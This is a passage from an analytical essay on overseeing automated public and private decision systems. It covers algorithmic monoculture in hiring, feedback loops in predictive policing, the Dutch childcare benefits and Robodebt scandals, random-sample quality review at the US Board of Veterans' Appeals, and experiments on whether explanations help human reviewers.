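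The researchers then trained models for different tasks on either the same people's data or separate samples from the same source. The error rates were nearly identical, but when models shared training data, there were generally more people whom every model failed. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In the image experiments, models trained from scratch had the most overlap in their failures, contrary to what the researchers expected. An overseer therefore can't infer how many people every system fails from a list of which organisations share components. She has to track the same people across organisations.

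*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Pymetrics trained its models for individual clients, and only 42 models screened applicants for more than one company. But it stored each applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad performance could count against an applicant at several employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. By contrast, in an earlier study where researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, the rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

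The team also had pymetrics run its models on a sample of applicants as if they had applied much more widely. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of the 495 models. But applicants would have to try 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. The study had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so it doesn't show how many of the rejections were mistakes.

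Buying from different suppliers may not stop employers from all rejecting the same applicants. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had language models from ten providers choose between pairs of invented applicants, both before and after post-training, the later stages of training that make a raw model follow instructions and behave as its developers intend. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. The later figure ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because post-training had made the models less favourable to older people. Some of the extra agreement was probably an improvement, though, because the models also got better at matching applicants' skills and experience to the job.

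A shared model can hurt employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, mention the danger that applicants will be locked out, but their proof is about the quality of the people hired. In their model, two firms each fill one vacancy, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always has to take its second choice. If the second firm makes its own ranking, it can often hire its first choice. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice of either is better on average than the second choice of either, so an independent ranking has some value to the second firm.

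Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this benefit can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy. Their proof assumes the advantage of first choices just described, and that the second firm does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human rankings and that each firm should use whatever the other does. Yet when both use it, their hires are worse on average than if neither had. A reviewer at either firm would see a sensible choice based on the best ranking available. The theorem shows that the loss can occur, but not that it is large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) works out the maximum loss in a related hiring market and concludes that shared algorithms don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

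Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the worry about exclusion itself. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will end up without a job whether or not the employers share a model. The firm that hires second can't take the person the first has hired, so it moves down the list and hires the runner-up. The ten-employer example doesn't specify the number of jobs, and passing a screen isn't the same as getting a job.

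This is a strong objection for hiring, although it matters less to the ten people if they are the same ten every year. It is much weaker for benefits, where the number of places needn't be fixed. If three programmes use the same faulty household record and all refuse a claimant, she loses three payments and nobody else gains one. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single model may make discrimination easier to detect and correct, because there is only one ranking to examine. But somebody has to examine it across all the employers, which isn't the job of any one employer's reviewer.

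### Sending patrols where the records are

Some systems produce the data they later learn from. Police who use software to plan their patrols will discover more crimes in the districts where it sends them. If they feed those discoveries back into the software, it may send them there again.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day the police draw a ball and send their only officer to the matching district. The police then put the ball back, and if the officer discovered a crime, they add another of the same colour. The mix of colours represents the system's estimate of where crime occurs.

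Let x be the share of balls that belong to A, and let a and b be the chances that an officer discovers a crime on a visit to A and B. The chance that the next ball the police add belongs to A is

xa / (xa + (1 − x)b).

If A has a lower crime rate than B, the chance that the next ball added to the urn is A's is always less than A's current share of the balls, as long as both colours remain, so that share tends to keep falling. Suppose the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. If the police patrol both districts equally, 47.6% of the crimes they discover will be in A, which is the correct share. But if they then send 47.6% of their patrols to A, only 45.2% of the crimes they discover will be there, and the next round will be lower still. The shares change more slowly in the urn because the old balls stay in it, but in the long run every patrol goes to B.

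If the two districts have the same crime rate, the urn settles on a random split that depends on how many balls of each colour it started with, and the police never learn that the rates are equal.

A perfect reviewer could read every incident report in the city and find no mistakes, because each describes a real crime that an officer recorded correctly. But the reports leave out the crimes in district A that nobody was there to discover.

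Reports from residents reduce the distortion but don't eliminate it, because they don't depend on where the police patrol. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the patrols' own reports. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police should discard 90% of the patrols' reports from A and 10% of those from B. In simulations with data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected urn sent all patrols to the busier of two districts, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%, the appropriate share. A reviewer of single files would have no reason to propose this remedy, because every report it discards is accurate.

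The model is much simpler than a real police force. It assumes that officers and residents record crime at its true rate in both districts. Ensign and colleagues doubt this assumption and warn that their correction might fail if it is false. Their results show that a feedback loop can arise even when records are accurate, but don't measure how strong the loop is in any particular city.

### Why this file and not another?

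The same kind of gap appears when an agency chooses whom to investigate. Suppose it asks 30% of foreign-born claimants for extra documents, but only 10% of everyone else. A reviewer may find each request lawful and reasonable, since any claimant's papers could be incomplete. She would have to compare the two groups to notice that foreign-born claimants are asked three times as often.

She would also have to make the right comparison. In the United States, the authorities may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the most successful group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When Bommasani and colleagues looked at each position separately, 10.62% of positions failed the test for Black applicants,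 and those positions received more than a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Neither the overall total nor a single file shows this pattern, so an agency that measures group differences by sampling has to choose its level of detail carefully.

Part of what went wrong in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal was how the tax authority chose which applications to check. It scored them with a risk model, and officials examined the ones with the highest scores. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model had used whether an applicant was a Dutch national as an indicator of risk, and called this unlawful and discriminatory.

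The officials who did the checks couldn't have seen this from their files. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they received no information about why the software had given an application a high score. They could ask for a missing invoice or contract, but they couldn't judge whether the software had selected a file because of the applicant's nationality. Even officials who handled every file fairly would have passed on the unfairness of the selection, because the people they checked most often had the most chances to lose their benefit over a paperwork mistake.

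An on-screen explanation that listed "not a Dutch national" as a reason might have let an official recognise the problem from one file. But the model combined several indicators, so nationality may have changed any one score only slightly while still changing which groups the authority checked most.

Other parts of the scandal were visible in single files. The tax authority often demanded that parents repay a full year's benefit because they had failed to pay or document a small part of their own contribution. Anyone who read such a file could see that the penalty was disproportionate, yet the country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it also criticised parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

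### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a fault that a reviewer could find in one file if she knew the law. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported to it with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply other evidence, the department could spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the average. But entitlement depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

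Suppose a woman earns 1,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits. Her tax record shows 13,000 dollars, which averages 500 dollars a fortnight over the year, so it looks as though she hid income for six months. A reviewer who knows that an annual average doesn't prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight can see the mistake without statistics on thousands of claimants. MiDAS made a similar mistake in Michigan.

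When people challenged their debts, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviews government decisions, set some of them aside because averaging couldn't establish that the money was owed. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that one ruling in 2017 found that the government couldn't legally enforce debts of this kind. Elizabeth Bundy, the senior official who ran the department's internal reviews, later told the royal commission into the scheme that she had never read the ruling.

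The tribunal could correct an individual debt, but its ruling didn't oblige the department to change how it calculated other people's. The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and carried on averaging, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports. The government didn't appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public, so the public couldn't see what the rulings said or how many there were. People who didn't know they had a case went on paying debts that the tribunal could have cancelled.

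This continued until November 2019, when the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had demanded more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) listed lawyers, the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner among the checks that did not or could not stop the scheme. The government agreed in its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* that such checks should have ended it long before the court case.

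Robodebt therefore limits the case against decision-level oversight. A single decision can show a systemic fault if the system applies the same unlawful rule to everyone, and the tribunal members had understood this fault more than two years before the scheme ended. But one debt couldn't show how many other people had received the same demand. The royal commission recommended a system for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal or policy issues and bringing them to the department's attention, so that officials who can change the rule find out when it has failed.

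## What does watching the whole system reveal and miss?

People who favour system-level oversight want somebody to find the rule behind an error, count the people affected and change the rule, which is more than the Australian tribunal could do. The idea is more than fifty years old, and one of the few rigorous tests of it had a discouraging result.

### Quality control for welfare decisions

In 1970 the US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that officials must give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, doubted that fair hearings alone would make decisions accurate. He thought agencies also had to attend to the "management side of due process". The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, has applied that phrase to errors in today's government systems. Mashaw proposed that agencies work out how to measure whether their decisions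 are accurate, timely and fair, and then evaluate them continuously. He set out this plan in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure.

Mashaw thought appeals couldn't do this job because they are "mysteriously selective". Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, returned to his proposal for the same body and explained the problem in more detail. Often only people whose claims the agency refused can appeal, so hardly anyone reviews the benefits it wrongly granted. Many people with good cases can't afford a lawyer or don't think an appeal is worth the cost. An agency that judges its accuracy by its appeals is therefore relying on an unrepresentative sample of its decisions.

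An agency also doesn't necessarily learn from losing an appeal. By the early 2000s the US Social Security Administration had found that decisions were sent back to its judges for largely the same reasons each year, and that getting cases back hadn't changed the judges' behaviour much.

Mashaw preferred reviewing samples of decisions. Samples cost less than reviewing everything and, if drawn properly, help the agency tell isolated mistakes from errors with a common cause. He also argued that an agency which reviews every decision has less reason to repair the system, because it is already correcting the errors one by one. The invented benefits agency might find and correct all 10,000 errors its faulty income rule causes each year without ever asking why they recur. This argument is a guess about how organisations behave, and Ho, Marcus and Ray don't fully agree with it. They think an agency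 that can afford to review everything may have strong reasons to do so.

### The choices that come before a decision

Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, similarly argues that the most important choices in content moderation, or deciding which posts a social media platform removes, come before any individual case. For instance, a platform has to decide how to word a rule, how to build the filter that enforces it, and how likely a violation must be before the filter removes a post. Regulators and scholars tend to picture moderation as a court, where a moderator applies a rule to a post and the user can appeal. Douek therefore thinks that giving users more rights of this kind produces "accountability theatre".

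Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), a commentary on her article, gives the example of volunteer mask makers who were blocked under a ban on mask advertisements. An appeal may restore one volunteer's post, but the ban will keep blocking others.

Deciding how certain a filter must be before it removes a post is the same kind of choice as setting a reviewer's criterion. A platform that removes more harmful posts by requiring less certainty will also remove more harmless ones. *Governing Online Speech* (Douek, 2021) describes a shift from prioritizing the individual post to balancing interests across the whole system. A reviewer who finds that one post was wrongly removed can't tell from that whether the filter strikes a reasonable balance, because every setting leads to some wrong removals.

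Klonick's *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023) accepts much of this, including that individual corrections often come too late and offer too little. Many of her complaints are about how Douek treats other scholars. Douek's "standard picture" of the field is based on eight works cited in a footnote, and Klonick quotes several of them to show that they already describe moderation as a complex system. Klonick's own 2018 article reported that algorithms did the vast majority of moderation without active human decisions. She also sees no evidence that scholars, rather than journalists or politicians, made regulators so interested in individual posts. Both points are persuasive, but neither affects whether an appeal can repair a filter.

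Klonick also accuses Douek of offering a false choice between individual and systemic remedies. But in a sentence that Klonick quotes, Douek asks for tools "beyond individual error correction", and adding tools doesn't require giving up appeals. Klonick is right that single decisions are part of the system and can reveal problems elsewhere in it. For example, Facebook's Oversight Board, an independent body that hears appeals about posts, used one case to recommend an outside examination of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, according to Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine*.

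Klonick's objections to Douek's remedies matter more. Douek proposes that platforms produce annual plans and compliance reports, with quality assurance and audits, and that a government agency enforce these requirements. She thinks it would be dangerous to let the agency enforce an undefined standard of "quality" over what people may say. That is a serious problem for speech but a much smaller one for benefits, where the state already makes the decisions and a statute sets who is entitled to what.

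She also warns that plans, reports and audits can themselves become theatre. She cites Ethan Bernstein's finding that watching factory workers more closely can lead them to hide what they do. This objection applies to any agency that reports on its own quality, and the best evidence for it comes from the veterans' board discussed later.

### How much a random sample can establish

In random-sample review, reviewers open files chosen at random so that the agency can generalise from them to all its decisions. How many files they need depends on what the agency wants to know. We assume for now that the reviewers recognise every error in the files they open.

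The agency may simply want to find out whether a certain fault exists. If the fault affects a share p of decisions, the chance that one randomly chosen file is free of it is 1 − p, and the chance that n files are all free of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the agency needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 decisions, reviewers need to read a random sample of 2,995 files, or about 3,000. (For any rare fault, dividing 3 by the fault's rate gives nearly the same answer.) If the agency makes a million decisions a year, that fault would affect 1,000 people, but a sample of 100 files would have less than a 10% chance of including even one of them. If the reviewers read 3,000 files and don't find the fault, the agency can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 in 1,000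 decisions, but can't conclude that it affects nobody.

To measure an error rate, the agency needs to know how far its estimate may be off by chance. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If 50 of 1,000 files are wrong, the estimate is 5%, give or take about 1.35 percentage points. The true number of wrong decisions in the year could plausibly be anywhere from 36,500 to 63,500. Halving the margin takes four times as many files. The total number of decisions hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 1,000 files gives a national agency about as precise an estimate as it gives a city.

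Comparisons between groups need far more reviews. To tell an error rate of p₁ from one of p₂, the agency needs this many files from each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the two rates are the same, the agency will wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the rates differ by the assumed amount, the agency will detect it four times in five. Larger differences take fewer files to detect. Telling 5% from 6% takes about 8,150 files in each group, while telling 5% from 10% takes about 430.

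At 12 minutes a file, the invented agency would need the following amounts of work.

| What the agency wants to know | Files | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 decisions exists | about 3,000 | 600 |
| The error rate, to within 1.35 points if it is near 5% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Whether two groups have error rates of 5% and 6% | about 16,300 | 3,260 |
| Which individual decisions are wrong | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |

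The first three rows together cost about 2% as much as the last. But if one of the two groups makes up only 2% of claimants, a simple random sample would need more than 400,000 files to include 8,150 from that group. Ho, Marcus and Ray suggest stratified sampling, in which the agency samples each group separately and takes a larger share from those it wants to study. They warn that staff may then take more care with the kinds of cases they expect reviewers to pick, and less with the rest.

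### A veterans' board that graded itself

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from veterans who dispute the Department of Veterans Affairs' decisions on their benefits, mostly disability compensation. Its cases are decided by human judges, not an automated system. But the Board ran a quality assurance programme of the sort Mashaw had called for and picked cases for it at random, which made it possible to test whether the programme worked.

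*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases. For almost 15 years, the Board had randomly selected 5–10% of its judges' draft opinions for review by a team of full-time attorneys. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote a memo to the judge, who could correct the draft before it went out. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and lose fewer cases on appeal. Veterans could appeal its decisions to a special court, which could reverse a decision or, far more often, remand it (send it back for the Board to reconsider).

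Chance alone determined which drafts the attorneys read, so the reviewed and unreviewed cases should have been alike in every other way. If the review had improved decisions, veterans should have appealed fewer of the reviewed ones, or the court should have sent fewer back. Ho and colleagues found no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals, and their estimates were precise because they had so many cases. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where Ho works, reports that remand rates were also indistinguishable.

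Yet for more than a decade the Board had told Congress and the public that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. According to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, the Board reported 94% accuracy in 2018, when it issued 85,288 decisions, up from 52,661 the year before.

The 94% was the share of reviewed drafts in which the attorneys recorded no error, and the Board counted errors very leniently. When the attorneys had found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three quarters of the time.

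These two figures conflict less than they seem to. Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the true error rate across all decisions could be far below three quarters. A remand also doesn't mean the veteran should have won, because the court often objects only to the Board's explanation. But the attorneys had checked those same decisions for legal error and had missed or not counted whatever the court then objected to. The Board also can't assume that the decisions nobody appealed were sound. Ho, Marcus and Ray note that, by the Board's own lenient count, errors were about as common in those decisions as in all its cases.

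The programme also gave the Board a reason not to look too hard for errors, because each one the attorneys recorded lowered the accuracy rate. Ho and colleagues conclude that the reviews were probably ineffective by design. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argue that the Board used the reviews to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy, which is the theatre that Klonick worries about. Ames had run the quality review office, so he knew it first-hand, but he also had a reform of his own to recommend.

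A lenient count can be reasonable. *How Much of What Quality* (Mashaw, 1980) considered the value of avoiding errors in Social Security disability cases. An average claim was worth about $30,000, and the agency spent less than $500 deciding it. On those figures, getting one more claim in every hundred right would be worth an average of $300 per claim, enough to justify spending 60% more on administration.

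But Mashaw distrusted this calculation because it treats all errors as equally bad. Refusing somebody who plainly can't work does great harm, while deciding a borderline claim either way does little, and reviewers may never agree on which borderline decisions are wrong. He therefore thought it reasonable for reviewers to concentrate on clear errors. The Board did roughly that, but then presented the absence of clear errors as accuracy, even though a hundred decisions with six clear errors could also include a great many arguable ones.

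The experiment tests less than its authors' harshest remarks suggest. If the attorneys recorded errors in only about six of every hundred drafts, they left the rest largely unchanged, so even perfect corrections could have changed few outcomes. If the memos had taught judges to write better opinions in general, the unreviewed cases would have improved too, and comparing them with the reviewed cases wouldn't have shown it. The study is therefore strong evidence that the memos did little for the cases they concerned, but weaker evidence about whether the judges learned anything from them.

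### What the auditors found later

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Board was doing little to check whether anyone had learned anything. Curda (2023) presented the GAO's findings to a House subcommittee in *VA Disability Benefits*.

By then the Board handled most new cases under a reformed procedure. In the 2022 fiscal year its attorneys sampled 1,779 such drafts and found errors in 144 (8.1%). The margin formula gives about 1.3 points either way. GAO estimated that 1,620 to 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions of this type may have contained an error. The attorneys counted only "undebatable" errors, and a majority of the attorneys and their chief had to agree on each one. Judges could ignore the memo, and the Board didn't track whether they corrected their drafts, so it couldn't tell how many of the errors had reached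 veterans.

The sample size was mostly adequate, but the Board handled the results carelessly. One official calculated the accuracy rate and nobody checked it. The Board had lost the original error counts for two of the four years that GAO examined, and the counts it reconstructed from old memos and emails didn't match the rates it had reported.

The Board also didn't know what caused its errors. The most common error, 31% of the total over three years, was sending a case back to the department for unnecessary rework. Officials suspected that judges were applying the old procedure's rules to new cases because they thought this would help veterans. System-level oversight should uncover misunderstandings that many judges share, and the error counts did point to one, but nobody had studied it formally. Another kind of error, deciding matters outside the Board's jurisdiction, fell from about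 20% of errors to 4% in a year, and officials didn't know why. They could see the drop, but they didn't understand the system well enough to repeat the improvement or to tell whether it was real.

Meanwhile, the court was still sending back, or remanding, all or part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. About three quarters of the reasons it gave concerned inadequate explanations, and remanded cases made up almost 14% of the Board's work. The Board told GAO that the court reversed only one or two dozen decisions a year outright, and that most remands came from agreements between the parties rather than from judges. Both are fair points about what a remand proves, but neither explains why the Board hadn't analysed the reasons for the remands.

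GAO also wanted the Board to study whether different judges decide similar cases differently. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had already found that the department didn't do this. The Social Security Administration draws "heat maps" of its judges' errors to see whether a mistake is widespread or keeps coming from the same person. The Board refused to do the study, arguing that judges must be independent and that the facts of each case differ. Mashaw's work partly supports this, because two judges can disagree about a borderline claim without either being wrong. But unless the Board compares its judges, it can't know whether their disagreements are harmless in this way.

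All four of GAO's recommendations were still open in 2024, according to the status notes in its *VA Disability Benefits* (2023). By then, the Board had assigned more than one official to the calculation and required judges to say in writing whether they accepted each correction.

### Forty names out of 40,000

A better-run agency would still face problems that come from the method itself. Suppose the benefits agency updates its software, and its error rate falls from 5% to 4%. Of its million decisions, 20,000 concern seasonal workers like the fruit picker. Their error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, so wrong decisions about them rise from 2,000 to 4,000, while wrong decisions about everyone else fall from 48,000 to 36,000. A random sample of 1,000 files would include about 20 seasonal workers, with around two errors among them before the update and four after. Nobody would notice the difference,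 and the agency would report an improvement.

Even if no group does worse than another, an average doesn't help the people who received wrong decisions. From a sample of 1,000, the agency could estimate that there were about 40,000 of them, but it would identify only about 40. The rest can get their money only if somebody looks at their files, or if the agency finds a common cause and traces everyone it affected.

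In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the procedure a person is owed depends on that person's interest, the government's interest and the risk of error. Ho, Marcus and Ray read this as a test of a system's overall accuracy, so on their reading quality assurance is a good way to satisfy it. Mashaw criticised the Court in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* for concentrating on technique and neglecting the values that due process should protect. He had proposed statistical quality control himself, but he evidently didn't think better measurement would settle what an agency owes a claimant.

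An agency measures only what the designers of its indicators thought to look for. The seasonal workers would show up if someone thought to sample them separately. The Board's attorneys worked from checklists of known errors, so they could report a wrong procedure but not a disagreement between two judges. A platform that checks only whether its moderators apply the rules correctly will approve every removal that follows from a badly written ban on mask advertisements. When a failure arises from interdependence between organisations, as when ten employers reject the same applicant, perhaps none of them has the data to measure it.

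Appeals and complaints are worth keeping despite their flaws as a sample, because claimants know some facts without needing an indicator, such as that the orchard closed in October. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend checking which judges, issues or types of case produce an unusual number of appeals. If seasonal workers suddenly appeal twice as often, for example, the agency can take a proper sample of their files.

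The assumption that reviewers recognise every error is also false, as the experiments on individual review show. Let h again be the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer recognises, and let f now be the share of right ones that she wrongly marks as errors. On average, the error rate she reports will be

m = p·h + (1 − p)·f.

If the true error rate is 5% and the reviewer recognises half the errors without raising any false alarms, she will report 2.5%. A larger sample doesn't correct this. With 100,000 files, she would still report 2.5%, give or take 0.1 percentage points, and the agency would be very confident of a figure that is half the true one. The agency would also need about 6,000 files instead of 3,000 to find a fault that its reviewers recognise only half the time.

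An agency that knew h and f could calculate the true rate as (m − f)/(h − f). It could estimate them by having a panel of specialists re-examine some of the same files more thoroughly. But if the wage register is wrong, the software, the reviewer and the panel may all make the same mistake unless somebody phones the employer. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that outside reviewers are more independent but know less about the work, while inside reviewers know the work but have to judge their colleagues or even their superiors.

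The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) raises the possibility of agencies using AI to evaluate all their decisions continuously instead of a small sample. That would eliminate the sampling margin and make even small groups easy to compare, but the formula for m would still apply. If a program read every file but detected only half the errors, it would report 25,000 wrong decisions a year when there were 50,000.

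## Does more information help overseers understand?

A reviewer who recognises only half of the errors she sees might recognise more if she had more information. The benefits agency could add wage records to each file, with the software's reasons or even its formula, and give managers a longer monthly report. But all this takes time to read, and it helps only if people can use it.

*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, lists ten limits of transparency as a way to hold algorithms to account. Three matter most here. An organisation can disclose so much that the important part is hard to find. People who see a problem may have no power to fix it. And someone can see how a system is built without understanding what it does, partly because that depends on the staff and institutions around it. Ananny and Crawford therefore want people to examine those staff and institutions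 as well as the program.

Overseers do need information. The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefits couldn't recognise a discriminatory selection partly because nobody told them why the software had picked a file. But Gaube and colleagues list the availability of relevant information as only the first of three conditions for successful monitoring. The overseer also has to notice the information and interpret it correctly.

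The review of the fruit picker's case can fail at each step. The date when the orchard closed may be missing from his file. It may be on page nine, where the caseworker doesn't look. Or she may read it and suspect that he is working somewhere else for cash. A longer file can supply the missing date, but it may also make the date harder to find, and it does nothing about her suspicion.

### A formula on the screen and three bathrooms

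*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on this question. Across four experiments, the researchers asked a total of 3,800 members of the public to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. They registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Four groups also had a model, which used either all eight facts or only the number of bathrooms and the square footage. Some of these people could see the model's formula, and others saw only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment, so any difference between the groups came from how the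 screen presented the model.

Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the actual prices. For each of twelve more apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own price estimate.

As the researchers had expected, people who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, which is the usual test of understanding. But they didn't follow their model any more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model followed theirs, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On ordinary apartments, participants with a model did better than those without one, but worse than the model alone.

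The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for these apartments were far too high. Everyone who had a model overestimated the apartments' value compared with people who had none. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the size of the correction didn't differ significantly, but people who could see the formula made worse estimates of the sale price.

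A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave very similar results. People who saw all eight parts of the formula did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating prices. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments.

The formula may have taken up attention that people needed for assessing the apartment. The later experiments support this. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw one in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

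The kind of mistake may matter too. The formula showed the factors the model used, but the mistake came from one it left out, the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms. A caseworker who sees "three months' wages × 4" on her screen faces the same difficulty, because seasonal work does not appear in the formula.

Seeing the model's formula made participants better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its mistakes. However, the participants were members of the public doing an unfamiliar job for a flat fee, and the evidence about mistakes comes from two unusual apartments. Professionals who used a model for years would probably learn its weak points.

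### Explanations that persuade and explanations people can check

Most systems are too complex for anyone to read their formula, so developers usually explain each output instead, for example by listing the facts that influenced it most. Zhang (2025) reports in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* that explaining AI recommendations has had mixed results so far.

In 2024, Julia Cecil and colleagues tested the effect of AI advice on personnel selection in five experiments with 1,403 students and human resources employees. Wrong advice made participants' decisions worse because they failed to dismiss it. In three of the experiments, some participants also got heat maps or charts explaining the advice, but these did little to reduce the effect of wrong advice.

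An explanation can also make oversight worse by making a recommendation more convincing. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites experiments in which teams that received explanations sometimes deferred to the AI instead of examining its suggestions. But it also cites a systematic review that found people rely on AI too little more often than too much. If reviewers are ignoring good advice, as most professionals did in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, a convincing explanation may improve their average decision by making them less willing to override the system, without making them better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

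To catch more of an automated system's mistakes, a caseworker reviewing a fruit picker's case needs an explanation she can check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the mazes were easy, explanations made little difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the mazes were hard and the explanation made checking the AI's route much quicker than finding one. The caseworker has nothing to check if the explanation is "Income too high: 0.82", but if it is "Yearly income estimated from July, August and September", she knows which pay slips to open and what to ask the fruit picker.

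Explanations may also help people who know less about a task, provided the advice is right. In a 2023 study of chest X-rays, Susanne Gaube and other researchers found that doctors who weren't radiologists benefited from correct AI advice when it came with an explanation. This only partly helps an overseer, since her job is mainly to catch wrong advice.

A third use is to point out what the reviewer doesn't already know. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that highlights the information in a case that complements the person's own, instead of listing whatever influenced the software most. A caseworker who has already read the wage records doesn't need a reminder that wages mattered, but she might learn a lot from being told that the software relied on an address she hadn't looked at.

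People also differ in how they take in information. Harvard's engineering school describes research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues which found that some people enjoy analytical thinking much more than others. A screen that suits one reviewer may therefore be too difficult for another.

These effects are hard to predict from what users say they like. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that researchers rarely test explanations on the decisions people actually have to make. Instead, they often give people a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's output, or ask whether they trust the explanation. The apartment experiments show that a proxy can mislead, since the formula that did best on the prediction test made the model's mistakes harder to correct. An agency that buys software with explanations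 should plant known errors in its files and count how many its staff catch with and without the explanations.

### How much detail suits the job?

Overseers often start by looking at too much detail. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many still tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

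They had better experiences when they worked from an idea of what the AI was good and bad at, or concentrated on borderline grades. They wanted to know more about its abilities and how it reached its decisions. The workshops recorded what a dozen people thought of the task, not how many grading errors they caught, so the results can't show that the preferred approach works better. But *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research finding that teams perform better when people accurately understand an AI's strengths and weaknesses, even if the AI itself is no more accurate.

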